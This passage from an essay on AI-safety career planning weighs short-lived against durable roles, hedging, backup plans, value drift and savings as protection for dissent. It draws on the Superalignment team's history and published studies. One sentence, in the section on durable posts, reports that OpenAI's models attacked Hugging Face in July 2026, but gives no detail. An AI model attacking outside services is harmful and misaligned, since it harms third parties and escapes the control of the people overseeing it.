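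The best-known early staff left with good options. Kelly became head of beneficial deployments at Anthropic, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*, and Reich could return to his professorship. Paul Christiano, who joined on the same day as Reich, has served under both administrations and is still a senior technical adviser. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed him to its board, which required him to recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. He has kept his post, but because evaluating models is the centre's main job, he has given up a large part of what he could do there.

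These are three of the most prominent people in the field, so they show how high the exit value could be, not what a typical engineer at the institute could expect. Kelly's move also points to a possible conflict of interest, because evaluators who see the companies they test as their most likely next employers have a reason to be lenient.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

The Superalignment team was closer to role A. OpenAI announced it in July 2023, with Jan Leike and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever as leaders, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team aimed to work out within four years how to control AI much more capable than people, but it lasted ten months.

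The team's best-known paper, from December 2023, was about weak-to-strong generalisation. People may one day have to supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully check. To simulate this, the researchers had a small model, about as capable as GPT-2, label training examples, often wrongly, and trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels. GPT-4 did better than the small model. When the researchers also trained GPT-4 to favour its own confident answers over the labels, it reached roughly GPT-3.5's level on language tasks. The method worked much less well on the kind of training that companies use to make chatbots helpful. The team also announced $10 million in grants for outside researchers.

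Both leaders resigned in the same week of May 2024, and OpenAI then confirmed that it had disbanded the team and that other research groups would absorb its work, according to Quartz. They gave very different impressions of why they had left. Leike wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *The Breaking Point* (2025), a commentary on the episode, also says that product launches and training runs used up the promised computing budget. Sutskever instead said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial", Fortune (2024) reported. He had voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive six months earlier, which may have made it hard for him to stay whatever happened to the team.

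A four-year goal was therefore a poor guide to how long the job would last. At role A's hazard rate of 0.5 per year, a job has a 34% chance of ending within ten months, so even a fairly cautious estimate would have allowed for it. Someone joining could have asked what would happen if both leaders left, and whether anyone outside the team could enforce the promise of computing power.

The members scattered. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which promised investors and staff "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles", according to Fortune (2024). Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks to continue the same kind of research. Pavel Izmailov, whom OpenAI had fired a month before the team ended, went to xAI and then to Anthropic, where he worked on supervising advanced models. Some others stayed at OpenAI, where John Schulman took charge of alignment before leaving for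 Anthropic in August.

Burns, a lead author of the weak-to-strong paper, also went to Anthropic. That was one of the best moves open to a researcher leaving OpenAI in 2024, but two years later he reportedly lost the directorship of CAISI because of it.

The team's lasting contributions were mostly things its members could take with them or had made public. Researchers elsewhere could build on the weak-to-strong paper without OpenAI's permission. In June 2024, after the team had disbanded, OpenAI published the team's study breaking GPT-4's internal activity down into 16 million features, many of which people could interpret. The promise of computing power and the team's standing inside the company didn't last. In a short-lived role, it makes sense to publish early and to train colleagues who will use the same methods in their next jobs, since an employer can abruptly cancel an unfinished four-year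 plan.

### Timelines and the peak of influence

The discount rate, r, depends on AI timelines. Someone who expects the important decisions about AI to be made within three years should discount later work heavily, which favours role A. In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Todd described three scenarios he plans around. The discount rates below are invented to match them.

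| Todd's scenario | What happens | r | Role A | Role B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | AI automates AI research within one to four years, and about five years' progress follows in a year or less | 0.4 | 11.1 | 8 |
| Medium | Automation takes until the early 2030s, or progress depends on building many more chips, which takes 3 to 10 years | 0.1 | 16.7 | 20 |
| Plateau | Current methods run out of steam, and progress waits for new ideas or much more computing power | 0.05 | 18.2 | 26.7 |

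Todd considers the plateau the least likely scenario. If the scenarios have chances of 40%, 40% and 20%, valuing each role in each scenario and then averaging the values gives 14.7 for role A and 16.5 for role B. Averaging the discount rates first, which gives 0.21, and putting that into the formula wrongly reverses the ranking, with 14.1 for A and 12.9 for B. This is because it understates how much the durable role gains if the period of influence turns out to be long.

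If the medium scenario stays twice as likely as the plateau, role A wins only when the chance of the fast scenario is above about 62%. Qureshi reports that Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 at 60%, which is close to that threshold. Someone who shares Clark's view should therefore be nearly indifferent between the two roles, and the exit values would probably decide the choice.

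Todd also argues that people should plan their careers around the years in which they can do the most good, rather than the date when AGI arrives. He expects those years to fall just before and after AGI, and if the change is slow, there could be important work for 10 or 15 years afterwards. He recommends planning over something like five to ten years, even for people who expect AGI sooner. That corresponds to an r between 0.2 and 0.1. A and B tie when r is one sixth, which is within that range, so his advice doesn't settle the choice in this example.

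A constant r makes every year worth less than the one before, so it can't represent a peak that lies in the future. A simple check is to compare the roles' expected yields at a particular time. Role A starts at 10 a year and role B at 4, but A is likely to end much sooner. Their expected yields are equal after about 2.3 years, and B's is higher from then on. At four years, the person has only a 14% chance of still being in role A, compared with 67% for B. Someone who expects the crucial period within two years should lean towards A, and someone who expects it in four or five should lean towards B, unless A's exit value is high.

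The peak also depends on the person. Qureshi's summary of Todd's view contrasts a fresh graduate with a senior government official. The official may have more influence now than they ever will again, and would waste it by spending two years retraining. The graduate has little to lose by waiting, because few people act on their advice yet, and in five years they might be running a team. In the fast scenario, however, the graduate's peak could come too late to matter. Graduates with short timelines therefore have a reason to look for roles where beginners do useful work quickly.

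Whether to spend time building skills first depends on the same numbers. Todd says a year of training that makes someone 20% more productive makes up for the lost time after four or five years, so it is worth it even for someone with a five-year horizon. This is slightly too generous, because someone who does nothing else useful during the training year needs another five years to make up for it, or six in all. With a constant discount rate, the year is worth it only if r is below about 0.18. But Todd also thinks many people could gain far more than 20%, for instance by retraining in machine learning or moving into policy. A year that raised later output by half would be worth it at any r up to about 0.4.

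### The case for durable posts

Role B's output of 4 a year is probably too low for the later years, because people in long-lasting posts tend to become more useful. One reason is trust. An AI company takes a risk when it shows an unreleased model to outsiders, and it is more willing to do so with people it has worked with before. In a letter asking for CAISI to be allowed to publish again, Senator Ted Budd called the experts at NIST a "trusted resource" for leading AI companies (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). An evaluator who changes jobs every 18 months has to earn that trust again each time.

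Seniority has a similar effect. If impact grows at a rate g for as long as the person stays, the value of the job becomes a ÷ (h + r − g), provided that g is smaller than h + r. At r = 0.4, role B would match role A if its impact grew by about 14% a year. A junior policy adviser who rises to drafting the minister's decisions could easily exceed that rate, but someone in a department that promotes strictly by length of service might not.

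Long-serving staff also remember what their organisation has already tried, which test gave misleading results and what a company promised in 2024. Some evidence from outside AI suggests that this is valuable. In 2007 the political scientist David Lewis compared the heads of US federal bureaus and found that those from the civil service got better management grades for their programmes than political appointees did. Career managers tended to have more experience in the bureau and longer tenure, and both were associated with better grades. This supports the argument only loosely, because the White House budget office awarded the grades and managing a programme well is not the same as reducing risks from AI.

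The strongest argument for staying is that a crisis may suddenly make someone's work far more valuable if they are in the right job when it comes. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a crisis each year, and being in the job when it happens would add 10 units of impact. This raises a by 2 in both roles. At r = 0.1, the values become 20 for A and 30 for B, so B's lead grows from 3.3 to 10. At r = 0.4, they become 13.3 and 12, so A's lead shrinks from 3.1 to 1.3. The calculation assumes both jobs offer the same chance to help, but if the crisis begins inside an AI company, a member of its safety team might be able to do much more than an official.

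Being in the job during a crisis is also not enough if staff aren't free to speak or act. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the government's testing centre had experienced staff, but its director resigned that month and it was under orders not to publish model reviews. Its staff could still test models internally and work with other agencies, so their presence probably had some value, though less than they might have expected when they took the job. Anyone choosing a post for its role in a crisis should ask who decides what the staff can say and do during one.

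People can sometimes build trust and seniority without staying in one post. Before Chris Fall became director of CAISI, he held several posts at the Office of Naval Research, directed the Energy Department's Office of Science, worked in the White House science office, and spent three years at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Some of these jobs lasted only a year or two. He stayed at CAISI for three months, but each earlier post had left him with colleagues and a record that people in the next part of government recognised. For someone with a career like that, the most important hazard rate is the chance of having to leave government work altogether, which can be low even when every post is short.

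## Whether hedging weakens commitment and impact

A researcher with savings, a saleable skill and an old job to return to might put in less effort, or leave sooner, than one who has none of these. They might also take on harder projects and tell their employer what they really think. Some evidence supports both possibilities, but nearly all of it comes from students, online volunteers and people starting businesses.

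### The case on each side

Hours spent on a second skill usually come out of the main project, which matters most to people with short AI timelines. Someone with a comfortable fallback also has less to fear from failing, and a standing offer of a well-paid software job looks most attractive just after a conference rejects their paper. A manager choosing somebody to lead a two-year project may pass over a person who seems half ready to leave. One interviewee in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, a collection of views on how much career risk to take, warned that academics who tell their adviser they may not seek an academic job will find it hard to get back on that path.

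On the other hand, many people couldn't take a grant-funded job without something to fall back on. Others take one, lose it and leave the field because they have rent to pay, even though they were good at the work and wanted to stay. A person who can afford to lose a job can also object to a bad decision or resign over it.

One former technology consultant describes saving half of each month's pay for a year. The savings made it easier to quit and later paid for time between jobs to research snakebites. That research led a large funder to recommend a $500,000 investment in a company working on diagnosis. Such stories are probably easier to find than stories of people who used up their savings without achieving anything.

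### Limit the downside, then aim high

80,000 Hours' *Be more ambitious* treats personal caution as the thing that makes ambition reasonable. Its argument has four steps:

1. Most things that people want for themselves have diminishing returns. Ten new friends aren't twice as good as five.
2. Helping other people has much weaker diminishing returns. Saving a second life is worth as much as saving the first.
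3. It therefore makes sense to be cautious about one's own life and much less cautious about impact.
4. In practice, people should first change or drop any option that could do serious harm or prevent them from trying again. They should then seriously consider whichever remaining option would do the most good if it went very well, meaning in the best 5% or 10% of outcomes.

Most people would rather have $10 million for certain than a 20% chance of $100 million, though the gamble is worth twice as much on average. Economists often model this by assuming that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of wealth. For someone who starts with $50,000, the certain sum adds ln(10,050,000 ÷ 50,000), or 5.3 units of wellbeing, while the gamble adds an average of 0.2 × ln(100,050,000 ÷ 50,000), or 1.5. The gamble would need a 70% chance of success to be worth taking. The value of saving each additional life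 doesn't diminish in this way, so a 10% chance of saving 200 people, which saves 20 on average, is better than a 90% chance of saving ten, which saves 9.

80,000 Hours adds three reasons to aim high. In fields such as research, a few people account for much of the total impact, so most of the average impact comes from rare successes. An ambitious attempt also shows people what they are capable of, and if it fails they can often return to something like their old position. Finally, 80,000 Hours has the impression that most people who try to do good are too cautious, which would leave less competition for risky projects. As an example of limiting the downside, it cites Bill Gates, who left Harvard to start Microsoft but made sure he could go back.

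The fourth step can mislead people who apply it mechanically. Suppose project X has a 10% chance of producing 200 units of good and otherwise produces nothing, while project Y has a 10% chance of producing 150 and otherwise produces 20. X has the better best case, but Y produces 33 units on average and X only 20. Comparing best cases works when ordinary outcomes contribute very little to the average, which may be true of founding a research field but probably isn't true of running a good evaluation team.

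The argument also depends on people judging their chances reasonably well. 80,000 Hours itself cites a survey in which more than 75% of players in the top division of US college basketball expected to play professionally, but only 2% did. Someone who sees a 10% chance of saving 200 lives can overestimate that chance by a factor of two and still do better than the safe option, because the gamble breaks even at 4.5%. If they are as overconfident as the basketball players, the gamble saves about half a life on average.

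Even people without that bias will tend to overrate the option that looks best, because errors in its favour helped put it at the top. If half the variation in their estimates is error, an option that appears to beat the average by ten units will typically beat it by five. 80,000 Hours acknowledges both problems and tells the most overconfident people to choose more realistic plans, but those people are the least likely to think the advice applies to them.

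Risky bets also do less good when many people make the same one. If 1,000 people each work on a project with an independent 10% chance of success, about 100 will succeed, and almost always between 70 and 130. If all 1,000 projects instead rely on one idea about how to make AI safe, and that idea has a 10% chance of being right, there is a 90% chance that nobody succeeds. The expected number of successes is the same, but the independent bets are better for the world because the hundredth solution to a problem adds much less than the first.

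80,000 Hours makes a similar point about donors. It considers it reasonable to give up a certain $2 million in donations for a 20% chance of $20 million, but doubts that it's worth giving up $2 billion for a 20% chance of $10 billion, especially if other donors' gambles depend on the same stock market. The second example is a weak test because the gamble has the same average payoff as the certain $2 billion. But correlated risk also matters in AI safety, where several major funders have a stake in the same few AI companies, so researchers whose risky projects need those funders aren't taking independent risks.

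### Who can afford the risk

Limiting the downside is much harder for some people than for others. A single person can sleep in a friend's spare room for two months, which a parent of two usually can't. 80,000 Hours counts being unable to support a dependant as an unacceptable outcome, so under its rule people with families have to give up some ambitious options or save for longer first. This doesn't refute the argument for aiming high, but it makes that advice mostly useful to people who already have some security.

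The anonymous interviewees disagreed about who should take career risks. One thought that exceptionally talented young people should embrace risk, because colleagues they impress will recommend them elsewhere if a job goes wrong. This person thought everyone else needs a solid backup, even if it's a job in an Amazon warehouse. Another said that people from disadvantaged backgrounds often stay cautious long after they have become easy to employ. This interviewee thought a good programmer with a Harvard degree who worries about making ends meet is "probably being way too cautious", even without $100,000 in the bank.

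A third interviewee was more concerned about working-class people with nothing to fall back on, and wanted the effective altruism community to make sure that everyone is okay. These views are compatible if the Harvard programmer can find a well-paid job within weeks and people without a safety net can't. Each person can check their own job prospects before deciding how much career risk to take.

The advice also varied by career. One interviewee said US graduates can try almost anything for two years and then start over at law or business school, where a failed startup may help their application. Another told law students who wanted political influence to begin in a mainstream job, because they would need the credibility. Both could be right, since business schools and Senate offices look for different things in a résumé.

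80,000 Hours chose these interviewees because it admired their work, so the interviews mostly leave out people whose career risks turned out badly. One interviewee said that people who don't mind career risk "seem to have done quite well". Someone surrounded by successful people would get that impression even if most risk-takers had failed and left.

### Experiments on backup plans

*How backup plans can harm goal pursuit* (Shin and Milkman, 2016) tested whether merely thinking about a backup plan makes people try less hard. In four experiments, the researchers offered people a small reward for unscrambling sentences well. A randomly chosen group first had to think of other ways to get the same benefit, such as other places to find free food on campus.

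| Participants | Reward | Sentences solved without a backup plan | Sentences solved with one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 at a university | A snack | 4.48 | 4.21 | −6% |
| 119 online | Skipping a five-minute task | 7.23 | 6.67 | −8% |
| 368 online | Skipping a five-minute task | 7.14 | 6.80 | −5% |
| 134 at a university | $1 | 3.32 | 2.38 | −28% |

In the last experiment, the people with a backup plan also said they wanted the dollar less, which statistically accounted for about a third of the difference. In the first online experiment, another group read about easy ways to save five minutes but didn't have to think of any. They solved 7.18 sentences, almost as many as people who had read nothing. So working out an alternative, rather than merely knowing that alternatives existed, seems to have lowered performance.

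These were ten-minute tasks with trivial rewards, and nobody's career depended on them. Several of the differences were barely statistically significant, which is a reason to want an independent replication, but nobody seems to have published one. Shin and Milkman also expect the effect mainly where success depends on effort, and suggest that an unattractive backup plan may do less harm. Whether a safety researcher's grant gets renewed depends partly on the funder's finances, which the researcher's effort can't change.

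The nearest related work is *First evidence for the backup plan paradox* (Napolitano and Freund, 2017), which reports five studies. In one, people could solve puzzles by logic or, for a smaller payment, look up the answers on a crib sheet they had prepared. Those who felt they had put more effort into the crib sheet were more likely to use it, although the time they had actually spent on it made no clear difference. This result is only correlational, because so many of the people randomly assigned a harder crib sheet to assemble dropped out that the researchers excluded the whole group. In a later study, a simulated negotiation with 204 people, simply having a backup plan did no harm, but people who thought their backup was very useful did worse because they switched to it more often.

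Solving 6% fewer sentences does not necessarily mean doing 6% less safety research, but the figure can show how much a loss of that size would matter. In the earlier comparison of roles, the short-lived role A was worth 16.7 units at a discount rate of 0.1, before counting exit value. Losing 6% of that is a loss of one unit, which a hedge offsets if it raises the exit value by 1.2. Losing 28% would require a rise of 5.6. In the durable role B, even the 6% loss requires a rise of 2.4, because the person is less likely to need the fallback early enough for it to do much good. So people in steady jobs have more reason to worry about distraction than people whose jobs may soon end.

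### When the fallback already exists

Having a backup plan in real life is different from inventing one in a laboratory. Mlynski and Mueller (2024) asked 345 first-term students at a German university whether staying at home with children was a possible alternative if their career failed, then followed them for three months. Among students who had serious doubts about their studies by the end, those with this alternative had lost more commitment than those without it. Among students with few doubts, having the alternative made no difference to commitment and was associated with higher grades.

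This suggests that a fallback mostly weakens the commitment of people who are already struggling. But the students reported their doubts and their final commitment in the same questionnaire, and the two were closely related, so the doubts may have been a symptom of falling commitment instead of a condition for it. Raising a family is also a very different fallback from writing software for a bank.

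A real safety net can also reduce effort. Mlynski and Mueller cite an experiment in which people set aside less time to study for an exam when they could retake it. So we can't assume that only thinking about a fallback is harmful and that having one is safe.

Research on people who start businesses covers higher-stakes decisions. Raffiee and Feng (2014) used a long-running US survey to study 1,093 people who worked full-time for themselves at some point between 1994 and 2008. In about a fifth of cases, they had started the business while still in a paid job. Once the founder went full-time, these businesses had a 33% lower hazard of ending than those whose founders had quit their jobs at once. If the hazard rate for founders who quit at once were 0.3 a year, 41% would still be in business after three years, compared with 55% of those who had kept a job at first.

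But the comparison only begins when the founder goes full-time, so it leaves out everyone who tried an idea in the evenings and gave up. Suppose half of all ideas are bad. Among 100 people who quit their jobs immediately, 50 have a bad idea. If another 100 start part-time and 30 give up after discovering their idea is bad, only 20 of the 70 who go full-time have a bad one. The second group would last longer even if keeping a job did nothing for the good ideas. Raffiee and Feng tested for hidden differences between the groups and found no sign of them, but such a test can't rule this out.

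Even if it explains the whole result, the part-time founders still gained something, because they found out before giving up their salaries. But testing a project part-time is slower. A researcher with ten free hours a week needs a year to do what would take three months full-time. This approach suits someone who can start with a small experiment, but it suits a large project with an approaching deadline very badly.

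The best evidence that security encourages risk-taking comes from Canada, which extended job-protected leave to a year for women who gave birth on or after 31 December 2000 (UVA Darden). Few parents can choose the exact day of birth, so comparing mothers who gave birth just before and just after the cutoff comes close to a randomised experiment. Gottlieb, Townsend and Xu (2022), in *Does Career Risk Deter Potential Entrepreneurs?*, found that the longer leave raised the share of women who became entrepreneurs by 1.9 percentage points. These women started incorporated businesses that hired employees, so the effect wasn't limited to freelancing.

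The right to return to an old job seems to have made the difference, though the reform also gave women more time away from work and longer benefit payments. The effect was modest, at two in a hundred, and most people who get a safety net don't use it to start anything, at least not within a year of having a baby.

France tried something similar in the early 2000s, when it let unemployed people stay eligible for benefits if they started a business. More people then started businesses, according to Equitable Growth's *Protecting against risk can help boost U.S. entrepreneurship*. Johan Hombert and colleagues, who studied the reform, found that the new firms started smaller than earlier ones but survived and grew about as well, so the insurance didn't just attract people with poor ideas. However, the firms' new jobs mostly replaced jobs at existing companies, so more projects don't always mean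 more total benefit.

None of these business studies measured how hard people worked. A fallback could make someone slightly less driven day to day and still persuade them to start a project they would otherwise never have tried. Shin advises people who worry about losing motivation to do everything they can for the main goal before making a backup plan, the University of Wisconsin–Madison reports. That may work for a single job application, but it is poor advice for someone whose visa expires 60 days after the job ends, because by then it is too late to make the plan.

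A reasonable compromise is to make a backup plan once a year and write down what would trigger it, such as the employer having less than six months of committed funds. The person can then ignore the plan until that happens. Nobody has tested this, but it would keep most of the protection while limiting the time they spend thinking about other careers.

### Value drift

Value drift, the gradual loss of the motivation that led someone into the work, is a different worry. A person might keep working hard for years while caring less and less about AI safety, especially in an outside job where nobody else cares about it. Charity Entrepreneurship warns that people lose their altruistic motivation faster than one would expect, and cites this as a reason against large savings, which a less altruistic future self might spend on other things.

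In the 2018 forum post *Empirical Data on Value Drift*, Joey Savoie judged which of a few dozen people he had known in the early years of effective altruism were still involved about five years later. Roughly half were not. The sample is small, and one person's acquaintances may not be representative. He also had to decide what counted as involvement, and someone who has left the movement may still be doing excellent safety research. Community surveys reach many more people, but those who have left seldom fill them in.

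If half of a group leaves within five years at a constant rate, the hazard is 0.14 a year, but that figure doesn't show why they left. An outside job may have changed some of them, as they got used to the salary and came to share their new colleagues' priorities. Others may have lost interest first and taken the outside job as a result. Still others may have lost a grant and been unable to find another.

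To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to follow people from before they left and compare those who lost funding by bad luck with those who kept it. The study of late grant renewals at the US National Institutes of Health did this for biomedical researchers. It found that even a temporary gap in funding pushed some of them out of US jobs for years, which supports the third explanation. The evidence on German students gives some support to the second, since the alternative seemed to matter mainly to people who already had doubts. Evidence for the first is mostly personal stories.

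Hedging is a mistake if it causes more people to drift out of the field than it keeps in. Suppose people lose safety jobs at a rate of 0.2 a year, and those without protection then have a one in three chance of leaving the field for good. They would leave for lack of money at a rate of about 0.067 a year. If savings and contacts cut that chance to one in ten, the rate falls to 0.02. The hedge then keeps more people in the field unless it raises voluntary departures by more than 0.047 a year, which is about a third of the whole rate implied by Savoie's count. An emergency fund is unlikely to have that large an effect, but three years at a bank, among people who have never heard of alignment, might.

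For people who worry that their values will drift, the kind of hedge matters more than its size. Having savings doesn't change someone's colleagues or way of life, but taking a better-paid job to build up those savings might. Someone who takes such a job can set a leaving date and ask friends in the field to hold them to it, though if their values change, they may no longer care what those friends think.

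### Savings and the freedom to disagree

An employee of an effective altruism charity, explaining why they hadn't signed a donation pledge, argued that savings protect a person's judgement as well as their comfort. Employers and funders sometimes go wrong, and someone who depends entirely on one of them will be afraid to ask unwelcome questions, look into a worry or quit in protest, even if they know they should. The fear can also affect them before they decide anything, by making them avoid thoughts that would put their income at risk if they acted on them.

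A critic replied that unhappy employees can look for another job while still working, and can blow the whistle with or without savings. The critic also suspected motivated reasoning, because anyone can imagine a remote emergency that justifies keeping their money. The point about job hunting is weak, because looking for another job only helps people who have already admitted to themselves that something is wrong.

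Hedging lowers the expected financial cost of speaking up. In the unhedged example from the expected-loss formula, losing the job costs $50,000, so an objection that carries a 20% chance of dismissal costs $10,000 on average. Halving both the length of the search and the monthly cost lowers that average to $5,500. The chance of dismissal is still 20%, because savings can't stop an employer from firing someone, as happened to some OpenAI staff in October 2026.

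We don't know whether people in AI safety speak up more when they have less to lose. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement with most of his family's wealth at stake, so some people will dissent even at great financial risk. We can't tell from his case how many others wanted to dissent but didn't. Comparing richer and poorer staff wouldn't settle the question either, because richer staff tend to be more senior, and senior people have more chances to object and more to lose.

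Good outside options might reduce dissent. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people who can easily leave a failing organisation have less reason to stay and try to fix it, although threatening to leave can also make managers listen. If a safety team's most employable members resign at the first disappointment, the team may lose the people best placed to persuade the company. Someone who resigns and explains why can still have influence from outside, but usually knows less about what the company does next.

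The kind of wealth matters too, because cash and employer shares both make it easier to afford a resignation, but a large shareholding also gives the holder a reason to want the company to succeed. An Anthropic employee with shares in the company wrote that these didn't much affect their decisions, and that they had thought about irrevocably committing all of them to charity, mainly to show that at least one employee had no such bias. Their account may well be accurate, but people are poor judges of their own biases.

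Independence from an employer is also different from independence from a funder. An evaluator with offers from five nonprofits can safely argue with their own director, but may hesitate to criticise a foundation that funds all five. A job offer from a friend at an insurance company could make them freer to criticise the foundation than the five nonprofit offers do.

### What each hedge costs the work

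The objections to hedging apply with very different force to different hedges.

| Cost to the work | Hedges | What they take | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly free | Notice and severance terms, a written return right, public evidence of finished work | A few hours, mostly before the job starts or in paid time | An employer refuses, or dislikes the question |
| Moderate | Savings, outside contacts, one general skill | Some donations or spending, and perhaps 60 hours a year | Choosing projects to please outsiders |
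| Heavy | A parallel career, or several years of better-paid work first | A fifth or more of working time, or years of delay | Lost impact, value drift and arriving too late |

Nobody in the debate seriously argues against hedges that require little sacrifice. A negotiated notice period does not distract anyone from their research, and publishing a finished study usually helps the work. A sensible employer knows how unstable the field is and will not see a question about severance as a lack of commitment, though candidates may worry about this. If an employer does take offence, the candidate learns something useful about that employer.

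Saving takes almost no attention once a monthly transfer is set up, so the main objection is that the money could do good elsewhere. Building networks and skills takes more attention, and is easiest to justify when it also improves the person's current work, as when an evaluator learns statistics they need for the next evaluation anyway.

The heavy hedges need to bring a much larger benefit to be worthwhile. In role A, spending one day a week on a parallel career gives up a fifth of 16.7, or 3.3 units, so it would have to raise the exit value by 4. Delay can lose more. Putting off a whole career by three years loses 26% of its value at a discount rate of 0.1, and 70% at 0.4. Those years may still be worthwhile if they teach skills that the safety work needs, but then they count as training, and the person should compare them with faster ways to train. As pure protection, they make sense mainly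 for people with dependants or debts who couldn't otherwise take the work.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Better data could settle several of these disputes. Researchers could study whether people with a fallback work less hard in real jobs, whether outside work changes what people care about, and whether savings make them more willing to object. A funder could compare people who narrowly won a career-change grant with people who narrowly missed one, asking both groups five years later what they were doing. The dispute over delay is also mostly factual, because it depends on how long a person's work can still influence AI. But nobody can know that in advance, so people have to act on their own estimates.

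Other disagreements would remain. Two people can agree that a project has a 10% chance of doing enormous good, and one may still prefer work that almost certainly does a little. 80,000 Hours would call this a mistake if the aim is to help as many people as possible, but few people have only that aim. A parent who turns down a risky post may understand the calculation and still give their children's security more weight than it does. Value drift raises the same difficulty. If someone comes back from two years outside the field less worried about AI, their old colleagues may call this drift even if the person thinks they have learned something.

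People also disagree about who should carry the risk. Three months' notice moves part of it from the employee to the employer, and a funder that pays for an orderly closure takes on a little more. An experiment could measure how that protection affects the work, but not how much protection employers and funders owe employees.
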